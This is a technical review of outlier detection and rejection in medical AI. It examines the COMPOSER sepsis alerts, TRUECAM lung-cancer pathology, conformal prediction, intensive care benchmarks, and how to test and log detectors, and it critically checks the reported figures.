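COMPOSER rejected septic hours about half as often as non-septic hours. About 3% of hours in Emory's intensive care units were septic. If COMPOSER rejected 13% of those and 26% of the rest, only about 1.5% of the rejected hours were septic. By the cost rule given earlier, staying silent for every rejected hour would be better than raising an alarm for every one, unless a missed case was more than about 65 times as bad as a false alarm.

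This may be because sicker patients have more tests and so more complete records. Only about 1% of septic patients had every septic hour rejected, since COMPOSER runs again each hour.

### How much of the improvement came from rejection?

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that had the same number of input features. These are the results at Emory, where neither system had been trained.

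| | Plain network, intensive care | COMPOSER, intensive care | Plain network, emergency | COMPOSER, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, the plain network would raise about six false alarms an hour and COMPOSER fewer than one, a reported reduction of 85.5%.

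Rejection can't explain all of the improvement, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's encoder and its weighting of old results. COMPOSER's training settings also list a "domain classifier", which developers normally use to make a network represent data from different hospitals in similar ways. Comparing COMPOSER with and without rejection would have been fairer.

Rejection seems unlikely to explain all of COMPOSER's reduction in false alarms in intensive care. Based on the specificities, the plain network raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours there and COMPOSER in 9.3%, a difference of 23.7 percentage points. COMPOSER rejected at most 27.8% of non-septic hours. For rejection to explain the whole difference, the plain network would have had to raise false alarms in at least 85% of the rejected hours, compared with 33% of non-septic hours overall.

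The alarm threshold may explain some of the rest. The researchers set it to give 80% sensitivity at the training hospital and kept it for Emory. If the scores of septic and non-septic hours follow bell curves, a network with an AUROC of 0.910 should have a specificity of about 85% at that sensitivity. The plain network's specificity was 67%, which suggests that its threshold was too low for Emory. Raising it might have removed around half of the false alarms without an outlier detector.

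The two false alarm rates may not be comparable either. When calculating the AUROC, the researchers silenced each model for six hours after an alarm, which limits it to about 0.17 alarms per patient-hour. The plain network's rate of 0.296 is above that limit, so it can't have been calculated with the silencing. COMPOSER's rate of 0.043 is only about half of what its specificity implies, so it may have been. Comparing the specificities is safer, and gives a 72% reduction in false alarms.

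An 85% fall in false alarms should have greatly increased the share of alarms that were real, but the last row of the table shows that in intensive care it rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. With 3% of hours septic, a specificity of 67% and a sensitivity of 80%, only about 7% of the plain network's alarms should have been real, rather than the reported 23.0%. Even with perfect sensitivity, the figure would have been below 9%. COMPOSER's own figures for Emory's emergency department are also inconsistent, since they imply that 27% of alarms were real, twice the reported 13.4%.

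The main text doesn't explain these differences. The researchers may have counted alarms or patients rather than hours, although their table labels the figures as hourly. The choice of unit can greatly change the results. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that 14.5% of another model's warnings were right when they counted one prediction per hospital stay, but only 4% when they counted every prediction.

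Some of COMPOSER's false alarms were still useful. About half were for patients who, within 72 hours, met at least one of six criteria for serious illness, such as needing a ventilator or having a suspected infection without organ failure.

### What to do with an indeterminate patient

The researchers admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. Neither sets off an alarm. "Indeterminate" is a more accurate label than "no sepsis", but this makes little practical difference if staff respond to both in the same way.

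They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that each kind can lead to a different action. For example, if a patient has a high score but few recent blood tests, the system could recommend ordering more. If the record is complete but the patient is unusual, more tests may not help, and a doctor might need to review the case.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

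UC San Diego Health introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a nurse opened the chart of a patient with a high score, a message gave a warning and the main reasons for it. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and chose to notify a doctor in more than half of them.

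The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, or 0.8 percentage points. The published reduction of 1.9 points is larger because it compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without the alert. The model took account of the season, the patients' other illnesses and similar factors. By that comparison, the alert saved 22 lives, whereas the simple before-and-after difference corresponds to about nine.

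More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the forecast that deaths would have risen. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.3 to 3.5 points, and the reduction was significant in only one of the two departments. The study had no comparison department without the alert over the same months, so other changes could have contributed. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, but nurses may have done so mainly for patients who were obviously ill. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024) notes that several of the researchers co-founded a company that sells such tools.

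*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, points out that few medical AI models progress beyond tests on old data.

The study can't show whether rejection helped, because COMPOSER always ran with it switched on. The launch also came with staff training and regular feedback, and doctors had adjusted the algorithm during a silent trial. The main text doesn't give the number of indeterminate patients or describe any message for them, since the alert appeared only for high scores. To a nurse, "indeterminate" would then have looked the same as low risk, much like the Helsinki detector's silent "no seizure".

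### Later sepsis studies

A later version of COMPOSER, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), adds a check for ambiguous cases. The system raises an alarm immediately when the risk score is above 0.75. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever or a positive blood culture, and the system uses these signs to rank sepsis and 18 similar conditions by likelihood. It raises an alarm if sepsis is in the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

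The researchers tested this on 754 emergency visits in 2024 without showing the alerts to staff. Adding the language model left sensitivity at 70.8% but cut false alarms from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient-hour, and the share of alarms that were real rose from 25% to 58%.

However, some of the improvement may come from the scoring rule, which favours the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if the system ranked sepsis among its top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if the system ranked sepsis first.

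Other recent work doesn't test rejection. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* uses COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) describes a trial in which AI assessed the care given to patients with severe sepsis, rather than predicting who would develop it.

### TRUECAM and slides from the wrong organ

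Pathologists examine lung tissue under a microscope to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two common cancers that need different treatment. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a set of safeguards for neural networks that make this distinction from scanned slides. The slides are so large that the software cuts each one into hundreds or thousands of tiles. In the basic version, the network classifies every tile and averages the results.

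If someone submits a slide of bladder cancer by mistake, the basic version will still classify it as one of the two lung cancers. The TRUECAM paper appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, according to Vanderbilt Health, where some of the researchers work. An earlier preprint gives detailed results.

An ordinary network can give two very different images almost the same features, which makes an outlier look familiar. TRUECAM reduces this problem by limiting how far the network can shrink or stretch distances:

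L₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L₂ × d(x₁, x₂).

Here d is distance, h(x) is the list of features for image x, and L₁ and L₂ are fixed limits. The lower limit keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper one stops tiny differences between images from changing the features too much. The last layer is a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training examples.

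In the preprint, the researchers tested the system on slides from 631 patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye or uterus. Most were bladder cancers, which can closely resemble lung cancer. The slides came from the same public archive as the lung slides, so the system couldn't use differences between archives to tell them apart.

The best outlier score for TRUECAM's main network was its lack of confidence, averaged over tiles. This score had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the same score from an ordinary network. Confidence is usually a poor way to detect outliers, but TRUECAM's changes to the network seem to make it more useful. Distance-based uncertainty worked better for two larger networks pretrained on large collections of slides, with AUROCs of 0.967 and 0.984, compared with 0.882 and 0.750 for confidence.

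A system with a high AUROC can still make many false rejections. To catch 99% of the out-of-scope slides, the main system had to reject 39% of the lung slides. At a looser setting, it caught 92.9%, and 95% of the slides it rejected were out of scope. But the test contained more than three times as many out-of-scope slides as lung slides, and these figures imply that it rejected about one lung slide in six. In a laboratory where only 1 slide in 100 was out of scope, about 19 in 20 rejections would be mistakes.

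### Ignoring uninformative tissue

Much of a slide shows healthy tissue, inflammation or dead cells, which are little help in identifying the type of cancer. During training, though, every tile gets the label of the whole slide, so the network learns to classify some healthy tissue as "adenocarcinoma".

To deal with this, the researchers sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their features. One contained mostly adenocarcinoma, one mostly squamous cell carcinoma, and the third a mixture of both. They removed the mixed cluster, which held two thirds of the tiles, and retrained the network on the rest. The system also ignores any tiles from a new slide that fall in the mixed cluster.

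Accuracy improved by 2.8% on slides from the training archive and by 8.1% on slides from another archive. Removing the same number of tiles at random made it worse, so the choice of tiles mattered. For the larger networks, the researchers used an ambiguity score,

ambiguity = 1 − |P(adenocarcinoma) − P(squamous)|.

A tile with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1. A pathologist who examined two slides found that the high-scoring regions lacked clear signs of either cancer. The filter removes ambiguous parts of an input rather than unfamiliar ones, but it also improved the detection of out-of-scope slides, raising the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.949.

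### What the error guarantee covers

TRUECAM also limits how often it gives a wrong answer by using conformal prediction, which produces a list of plausible answers instead of just one. For each of 100 calibration patients with a known diagnosis, the system calculates 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct cancer. For a 5% error limit, it uses the 96th smallest of these values as the cut-off.

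If the cut-off is 0.7, the list for a new patient includes every cancer with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 therefore produce a list with one cancer, while 0.6 and 0.4 produce a list with both, which means the result is uncertain and a pathologist has to decide.

On average, the list will include the correct cancer for at least 95% of patients, if new patients resemble the calibration patients. But the system can still be wrong in more than 5% of the cases where it gives a single answer. If it gives no single answer for 50 of 100 patients and is wrong about 5 of the others, it meets the 5% limit, but 10% of its single answers are wrong.

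In a test on 89 patients, the original network misclassified 14. With TRUECAM and a 5% limit, the system made fewer than 4 errors and gave no definite answer for roughly 15 patients. That is about 1.5 referrals for each error avoided, although some of the improvement came from better accuracy rather than from withholding answers.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) used the same approach on prostate biopsies. Across 794 predictions, errors in detecting cancer fell from 14 to 1, but the system flagged 22% of predictions as unreliable. It raised about 13 flags for each error avoided, partly because the original system made few errors.

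The guarantee fails when out-of-scope slides are included. When half the patients had other cancers and the system didn't screen them out, the share of patients whose list included the correct answer fell from 95% to 47.8%. A drop of about half is expected, since neither lung cancer can be correct for a bladder slide.

TRUECAM screens out as many of these slides as possible, then makes its lists longer to compensate for any it misses. If 3% of the slides that get through are out of scope, the lists have to include the right answer for about 98% of the lung slides to reach 95% overall, so the system gives more indeterminate answers. This restores the average, but it doesn't help a patient whose bladder cancer slide got through and was labelled as lung cancer. The adjustment also needs calibration data with a realistic share of out-of-scope slides, and a laboratory may not know that share in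 advance.

The researchers didn't test TRUECAM with pathologists making the final decision. A pathologist can still diagnose a slide that the software declines to classify, so an "unsure" result has a clearer next step than an "indeterminate" one in sepsis. It remains unknown how much time those referrals would take or whether patients would do better.

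## Testing the outlier detector on patients and faults it has not seen

TRUECAM rejected most of the slides from other organs, but a laboratory might also receive lung slides with an unfamiliar stain or a rare tumour. A good result on one kind of outlier is weak evidence that the detector will catch other kinds. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* that nobody can test every possible outlier, so they recommend concentrating on the ones a hospital is likely to encounter.

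### A test procedure

A developer could test an outlier detector like this:

1. List the patient groups, hospitals, devices and faults that the system might encounter but that its training data doesn't cover.
2. Keep every example of them out of the training data and out of the data for choosing settings.
3. Take the familiar test inputs from new patients, who contributed nothing to the training data.
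4. Corrupt single features in familiar records, for example by multiplying one value by 10.
5. Fix one rejection limit before looking at any test results.
6. For each kind of outlier, measure how well the detector's scores separate it from familiar inputs and how many errors the detector makes at the fixed limit.
7. Run the classifier on every test input, including the rejected ones, and check whether it makes more mistakes on those the detector rejected.

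Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain patient groups for the test. Most studies exclude some patients, perhaps because of their age or treatment, and a developer can use these patients as outliers without losing any training data. If there are too few, the developer can remove a group from the training data and train a new detector without it. They recommend testing the detector on patients with different fixed characteristics, such as age, patients in different circumstances, such as those on a ventilator, and patients with a new disease.

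The test used intensive care records from Amsterdam, on which the model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care again after discharge. The familiar records came from patients' last day in intensive care, so patients further from discharge should have looked less familiar. Five of the six detectors rated them that way. For patients with COVID-19, a disease missing from the training data, the AUROC was above 0.70 for three detectors and above 0.90 for a fourth.

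Familiar test inputs need to come from new patients because a random split can put records from one patient in both the training and the test data. Those test records then look more familiar than a real new patient's would. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured this effect on six general-purpose data tables with records grouped by, for example, user or region. When they replaced the familiar test records with records from new groups, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 0.05 to 0.16, and the detectors' ranking changed.

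The rejection limit should also stay the same throughout the test. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that many benchmarks set a new limit for each kind of outlier, which a hospital can't do because it doesn't know what will arrive next. They tested one detector on small photographs with a single limit that rejected 5% of familiar images. It missed 4% of the outliers from one collection, 11% from a second and 51% from a third, even though its AUROC for the third was a seemingly good 0.90.

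### Which class counts as positive

Besides the AUROC, many papers report "FPR@95", the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers disagree about which class is positive, and some don't say. The same name can therefore refer to two different measures:

- If outliers are positive, the limit catches 95% of outliers, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.
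- If familiar inputs are positive, the limit accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of outliers that the detector misses.

A detector's FPR@95 can depend heavily on whether outliers or familiar inputs count as the positive class. Suppose outlier scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for outliers. The AUROC is 0.81. A rejection limit of −1.3 catches 95% of the outliers but also rejects 90% of familiar inputs. A limit of 1.6 accepts 95% of familiar inputs but misses 43% of the outliers. One paper could therefore correctly report an FPR@95 of 90% for this detector, and another could correctly report 43%.

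Measuring missed outliers at a fixed rate of false rejections is usually more useful to a hospital, because the hospital can decide how many familiar patients it is willing to reject but can't control which outliers arrive.

AUROC also doesn't show how sensitive the results are to the exact limit. Two detectors can separate a test set perfectly, one with a wide gap between the two groups of scores and the other with almost none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend plotting both error rates against the limit. If either curve is steep near the chosen limit, a small change in the equipment could greatly change the number of rejections.

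### An intensive care benchmark

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná; preprint 2023, journal version 2025) compared 24 detectors on two public collections of intensive care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. eICU had 54,826 patients from many hospitals after the researchers removed incomplete records and short stays, and MIMIC-IV had 18,180. The classifiers used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers turned each series of measurements, such as heart rate, into 42 numbers by calculating six statistics over each of seven stretches of time.

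Seven of the detectors were density models, which learn what familiar records look like without using the classifier. The other 17 were add-on detectors, which use a trained classifier's output or internal features. The researchers tried each add-on with three types of neural network: a plain one, a ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers, and a transformer, which accounts for relationships between inputs.

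For far outliers, they trained on one collection and tested on patients from the other. For near outliers, they divided a single collection. For example, they trained on patients over 70 and treated younger adults as outliers. These are some of the AUROCs, with the training collection at the top of each column:

| Detector | eICU: other collection | eICU: ethnicity | eICU: age | MIMIC-IV: other collection | MIMIC-IV: first care unit | MIMIC-IV: age |
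|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, plain network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours, transformer | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder (density model) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
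| Confidence, plain network | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Confidence, transformer | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The best detectors caught far outliers almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00. One of them was the autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it, which it does poorly for unfamiliar records. To catch 95% of the far outliers, it had to reject 17.5% of familiar patients in eICU but only 0.2% in MIMIC-IV.

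Hardly any detector could recognise patients from an age group absent from its training data. To catch 95% of the younger adults, the autoencoder had to reject 94% of familiar patients in eICU and 91% in MIMIC-IV. Random rejection would have meant rejecting 95% of familiar patients. Results for men, after training on women, were also close to chance.

The success with far outliers also calls for caution. The researchers prepared the two collections with different software, and one of their six statistics was the number of times staff had measured something. A detector may have detected differences in how the hospitals record data rather than differences between their patients. A detector with an AUROC near 1.00 could also reject nearly every patient from the other collection. The system would then almost never give a mortality prediction at a new hospital, even if its predictions there were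 good.

No detector was best in every test, so a developer can't safely choose one from someone else's rankings. A normalizing flow, which learns to transform the training data into a bell curve, did best on COVID-19 in Amsterdam. In the benchmark, it perfectly separated MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients. But after training on patients from MIMIC-IV's cardiovascular unit, it had an AUROC of only 0.32 for patients from other units, which is worse than chance.

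Confidence scores were usually worse than distances, and sometimes much worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.13 means that if we picked one patient from each collection at random, the plain network would be more confident about the outlier 87% of the time. Hein and colleagues' proof about distant inputs predicts this kind of behaviour. Reversing the score wouldn't reliably fix this, because the same score had an AUROC of 0.66 for patients from other care units. The transformer avoided the worst results, but in a simple two-feature example its confidence also rose in some directions away from the training data.

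### Multiplying one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also took familiar records and multiplied a single feature by a factor, which resembles a misplaced decimal point or a mistake in the units. They repeated the test with 100 different features for each factor. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | eICU ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | MIMIC-IV ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
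| Nearest neighbours, plain network | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, transformer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Local outlier factor (density model) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Confidence, plain network | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Nearest neighbours often failed to detect errors as large as a heart rate of 800, which is impossible. One abnormal number among several hundred may have little effect on the features inside a network, especially if the network hardly uses that number to predict mortality. Local outlier factor did better, probably because it worked on the records themselves. The plain network wrongly became more confident as the errors became more extreme.

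No detector was perfect, even at a factor of 1,000. One reason may be that some of the statistics are at or near zero, so multiplying them changes them little or not at all. For errors in raw measurements such as heart rate, a limit on each feature would be simpler and more reliable than any of these detectors.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) improved on some of these results in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*. Their detector uses a type of network in which each training example changes only the parts that respond to similar values. It compares the trained network with an untrained copy. An input that mainly activates parts that training left unchanged is probably unfamiliar. On eICU, with features from a transformer, the AUROCs for the three factors were 0.65, 0.83 and 0.90, higher than for nearest neighbours with the same transformer. Local outlier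 factor still did better at all three, by a wide margin at a factor of 10 and a narrow one at 1,000. For the different age group, the new detector's AUROC was 0.505.

### Why a different age group is hard to detect

The age result is less surprising because the detector was not given the patients' ages. Canevaro and colleagues, who used the same test, explain that the feature used to divide the groups was removed from the data. A 69-year-old counted as an outlier and a 71-year-old did not, although their heart rates and blood tests may be much the same. A real hospital would know each patient's age, and if the training data covered only people over 70, a limit on age would catch every younger patient.

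An AUROC close to 0.5 may also hide some useful detections. Suppose 90% of the younger patients are indistinguishable from the older ones, while the other 10% are clearly different and the detector gives all of them the highest scores. The AUROC is then

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.55.

A detector that found every patient who really differed would therefore look almost useless. The classifier might also be right about most of the other 90%, because it was trained on patients just like them. In that case, rejecting them would do more harm than good.

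The benchmark doesn't report how accurate the mortality predictions were for the outliers, so its results can't distinguish this kind of detector from one that is just poor at detecting outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues accept that overlap may explain the poor results for near outliers, but point out that it explains much less well why detectors miss a feature multiplied by 10. They therefore still see plenty of room for improvement.

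Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested popular detectors on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. The detectors did well on some kinds of outlier but failed on near outliers, which are images close to the training data. A near outlier may show a disease the classifier was not trained on, so its similarity to the training data doesn't make the classifier's answer safe.

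### Unfamiliar inputs or likely errors?

Researchers disagree about what an outlier detector should reject. Some think it should reject unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the classifier is right about them, while others think it should reject inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong.

Checking for unfamiliar inputs is useful because nobody can estimate the classifier's accuracy where there are no labelled examples. The classifier's own confidence is not a reliable substitute, since it can be highest where there are no data. For this reason, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend density models over confidence scores. An unfamiliarity check can also catch a fault, such as a loose electrode, that staff should know about even if the classifier's answer happened to be correct.

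The argument for detecting likely errors rather than unfamiliar inputs is that wrong answers harm patients, and a classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Rejecting a correct prediction wastes a clinician's time or, if the default is negative, can cause a missed detection. An unfamiliarity check also accepts ambiguous inputs, which the classifier often gets wrong.

Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use both tests. An autoencoder first checks whether a new input is close to the training data. A second check estimates whether the classifier was accurate on similar training examples. They prepare the second check in four steps:

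1. Create artificial examples by adding random noise to the training data.
2. Find the k training examples closest to each artificial one.
3. Label the artificial example "reliable" if the classifier's accuracy on those k examples is above a chosen threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. Train a second classifier to predict this label for new inputs.

A hospital can then use both checks without receiving any patient's data, which solves a privacy problem of storing the training examples. But the classifier's accuracy on its own training data may be misleading, because a flexible classifier can be right about nearly all the examples it learned from, and every region would then look reliable. It would be safer to use predictions from cross-validation, which tests the classifier on examples it hasn't seen.

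The second check is of little use far from the training data, where even the closest examples aren't similar, so the unfamiliarity check is still needed. But errors are the better measure for evaluating the detector, because two detectors can be equally good at recognising unfamiliar patients and differ greatly in how much harm they prevent.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients at a new hospital, and two detectors each reject 300 of them. The first detector's rejections include 30 of the wrong predictions, so the error rate among accepted patients is still 10%, as would be expected if it had rejected patients at random. The second detector's rejections include 70 of the wrong predictions, which reduces the error rate among accepted patients to 4.3%. A test that only counts how many of the hospital's patients each detector rejects would give both the same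 score.

### Rejected slides and wrong diagnoses

Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) built an early example of the first kind of detector in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*. They trained a network to tell slides of follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from slides of a harmless enlargement of the lymph nodes that can look very similar. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network many times with random parts switched off and calculated how much its answers varied.

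On familiar data, wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty. The researchers could remove all the errors by setting a separate uncertainty limit for each diagnosis and rejecting the slides above it, which were 23% of the total. With a single limit for all diagnoses, they had to reject 36%.

They then trained the network only on slides from their own centre and tested it on a set that included slides from other centres, whose laboratories stained the tissue differently. The AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 1.0 to between 0.63 and 0.69. A limit that rejected at most 10% of predictions on the centre's own slides rejected more than 50% of those on external slides, so the check detected the change. But the network was no more accurate on the external slides that passed the check than on the test set as a whole.

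Training on slides from several centres solved the problem in this study. The uncertainty score was a useful warning that the network didn't suit the new slides, but it couldn't identify which diagnoses were safe to use.

More recent work supports the view that unfamiliar patients get worse predictions on average. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, reports lower accuracy for such patients when clinical models are used to predict falls and to compare the quality of intensive care units. In those comparisons, poor predictions for unusual patients could make a unit look better or worse than it is. These results are more relevant to a hospital than how well a detector separates two datasets, although lower average accuracy doesn't mean that most of the individual predictions were wrong. The thesis also concludes that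 current detectors still struggle with subtle differences, so the main finding of the 2023 benchmark still holds.

A detector that works for one kind of prediction may also fail for another. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested cancer survival models on scans made with settings that were missing from the training data. It measured both the accuracy of the predictions and how well detectors recognised the unfamiliar scans. Common detectors designed for classifiers could fail on this task. A survival model estimates risk over time instead of choosing between classes, so it has no class probabilities from which to calculate a confidence score.

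### New patients and new diseases

Some of the disagreement about near outliers comes from using one term for two situations. A patient from a new hospital may have a disease the classifier was trained to recognize, so it can still give the right answer. Another patient may have a disease it wasn't trained to recognize, in which case every answer it can give is wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that a detector should accept the first patient and reject the second. Gutbrod and colleagues' medical-image benchmark similarly has a separate category for familiar classes whose images have changed in appearance.

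Existing scores do not distinguish well between new people and unknown classes. In a hand-gesture dataset from Wu and colleagues' study, the classifier's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar people, 0.51 for known gestures from new people and 0.76 for an unknown gesture. A confidence threshold high enough to reject most examples of the unknown gesture would therefore also have rejected many known gestures from new people. Distance was much better at detecting the unknown gesture, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.18 for confidence, but it also flagged new people.

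They solve this by measuring how unusual a new group normally looks. They divide the training data into up to five parts, keeping each group whole, and score each part against the others. This shows what distances to expect from a new group with known classes. They combine three distances with the classifier's confidence, giving less weight to any distance by which new groups systematically rank as more or less unusual than familiar ones. They also give confidence less weight if it is rarely high for the groups they left out.

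Across 14 data tables, this method did better than 16 other detectors. Its average AUROC was 0.074 higher than that of a nearest-neighbour check tuned to be as tolerant of new groups as possible. These weren't clinical tests, but a developer with data from several hospitals could use the same idea to set an ordinary distance limit. For each hospital, the developer would measure its patients' distances from those at all the others, then choose a limit that accepts most patients. Data from only two or three hospitals would give a poor idea of how different the next one might be.

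### Training on a few known outliers

A developer who knows which outliers to expect can also train the detector on examples of them. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) did this for a network that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. Their detector, RF-Deep, is meant to catch scans of other diseases or other parts of the body that reach the network by mistake.

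The network outlines any area it classifies as tumour. RF-Deep cuts out four boxes around the outlined area and collects the network's internal features for each box. A random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, then estimates the probability that the scan is an outlier. The researchers trained the forest on lung cancer scans and outlier scans. Performance levelled off at about 20 scans of each kind.

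In the table, "missed" is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of lung cancer scans. The Mahalanobis detector used the same network features but was not trained on any outliers.

| Outlier scans | RF-Deep: AUROC | RF-Deep: missed | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs | 0.96 | 15% | 0.87 | 45% |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 negative | 0.93 | 26% | 0.85 | 59% |
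| Kidney cancer | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 3% |
| Healthy pancreas | 1.00 | 0% | 0.99 | 3% |
| COVID-19 positive, not used in training | 0.95 | 26% | 0.71 | 96% |
| Breast cancer, not used in training | 0.97 | 10% | 0.96 | 10% |

Training on known outliers helped most with other chest diseases, which are the near outliers here. For the first four rows, the researchers trained a separate forest on each kind of outlier. They recommend averaging the forests because a hospital usually won't know which kind is coming, but averaging raised the share missed to 20% for blood clots and 33% for COVID-negative scans.

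The last two rows are mixed evidence that RF-Deep can recognise diseases it wasn't trained on. The COVID-positive scans came from the same archive as the COVID-negative ones in the training data, so they weren't entirely new. For breast cancer, Mahalanobis distance did almost as well without using any known outliers. In a stricter test, the researchers left out each of the four training collections in turn and tested RF-Deep on it. RF-Deep then missed 26% of the blood-clot scans and 43% of the COVID-negative ones. The researchers didn't compare RF-Deep with nearest neighbours.

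The averaged forests also did poorly when the network had outlined less than about 4 cubic centimetres, misclassifying 69% of the blood-clot scans and 54% of the COVID-negative ones. A doctor may well find a small false tumour harder to dismiss than a large one in an impossible place.

In this task, the network gets most unfamiliar scans wrong, because none of the outlier scans is supposed to show lung cancer and any tumour it outlines in them is therefore an error. It was already right on the scans where it outlined nothing, which made up 10% of the blood-clot scans and about a third of each of the other three training collections.

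Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan removed one group of image-processing settings from the familiar training scans, then tested RF-Deep on lung cancer scans made with those settings. It wrongly rejected 44% of them, compared with about 4% for each of the other two groups of settings. The researchers attribute the higher rate to other differences between the scans that happened to coincide with these settings. The tumour network was about equally accurate with all three groups, so many of the rejected scans probably had usable outlines.

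## Running the system: what staff see and when to retrain

An outlier limit that works well in testing may work badly a year later because patients and equipment change. A hospital can notice this only if the system records what it rejected and why.

### What to record

For every input, the log should hold:

- the time, the patient and the device
- the outlier distance, the number of missing values and every feature that has its own limit
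- which limit the input crossed, if any
- the classifier's answer, even if the system discarded it
- the version of the software and of the reference data.

The discarded answer may be the most useful item, though it is easy to leave out. If experts label a sample of the inputs, the hospital can use these answers to calculate what share of correct detections and what share of false alarms the outlier detector removes. Without them, the hospital can't tell whether the rejections helped.

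Storage shouldn't be a problem. A detector that scores three EEG channels every 16 seconds produces 16,200 records a day for each baby, or a few megabytes. The system should also keep the raw signal for rejected epochs, because an expert can't reliably tell a loose electrode from an unusual seizure by looking at 22 numbers.

Staff need to see much less than this. Besides shading rejected stretches grey, the display could give a short reason when someone can act on it, such as "Left frontal electrode: amplitude too high".

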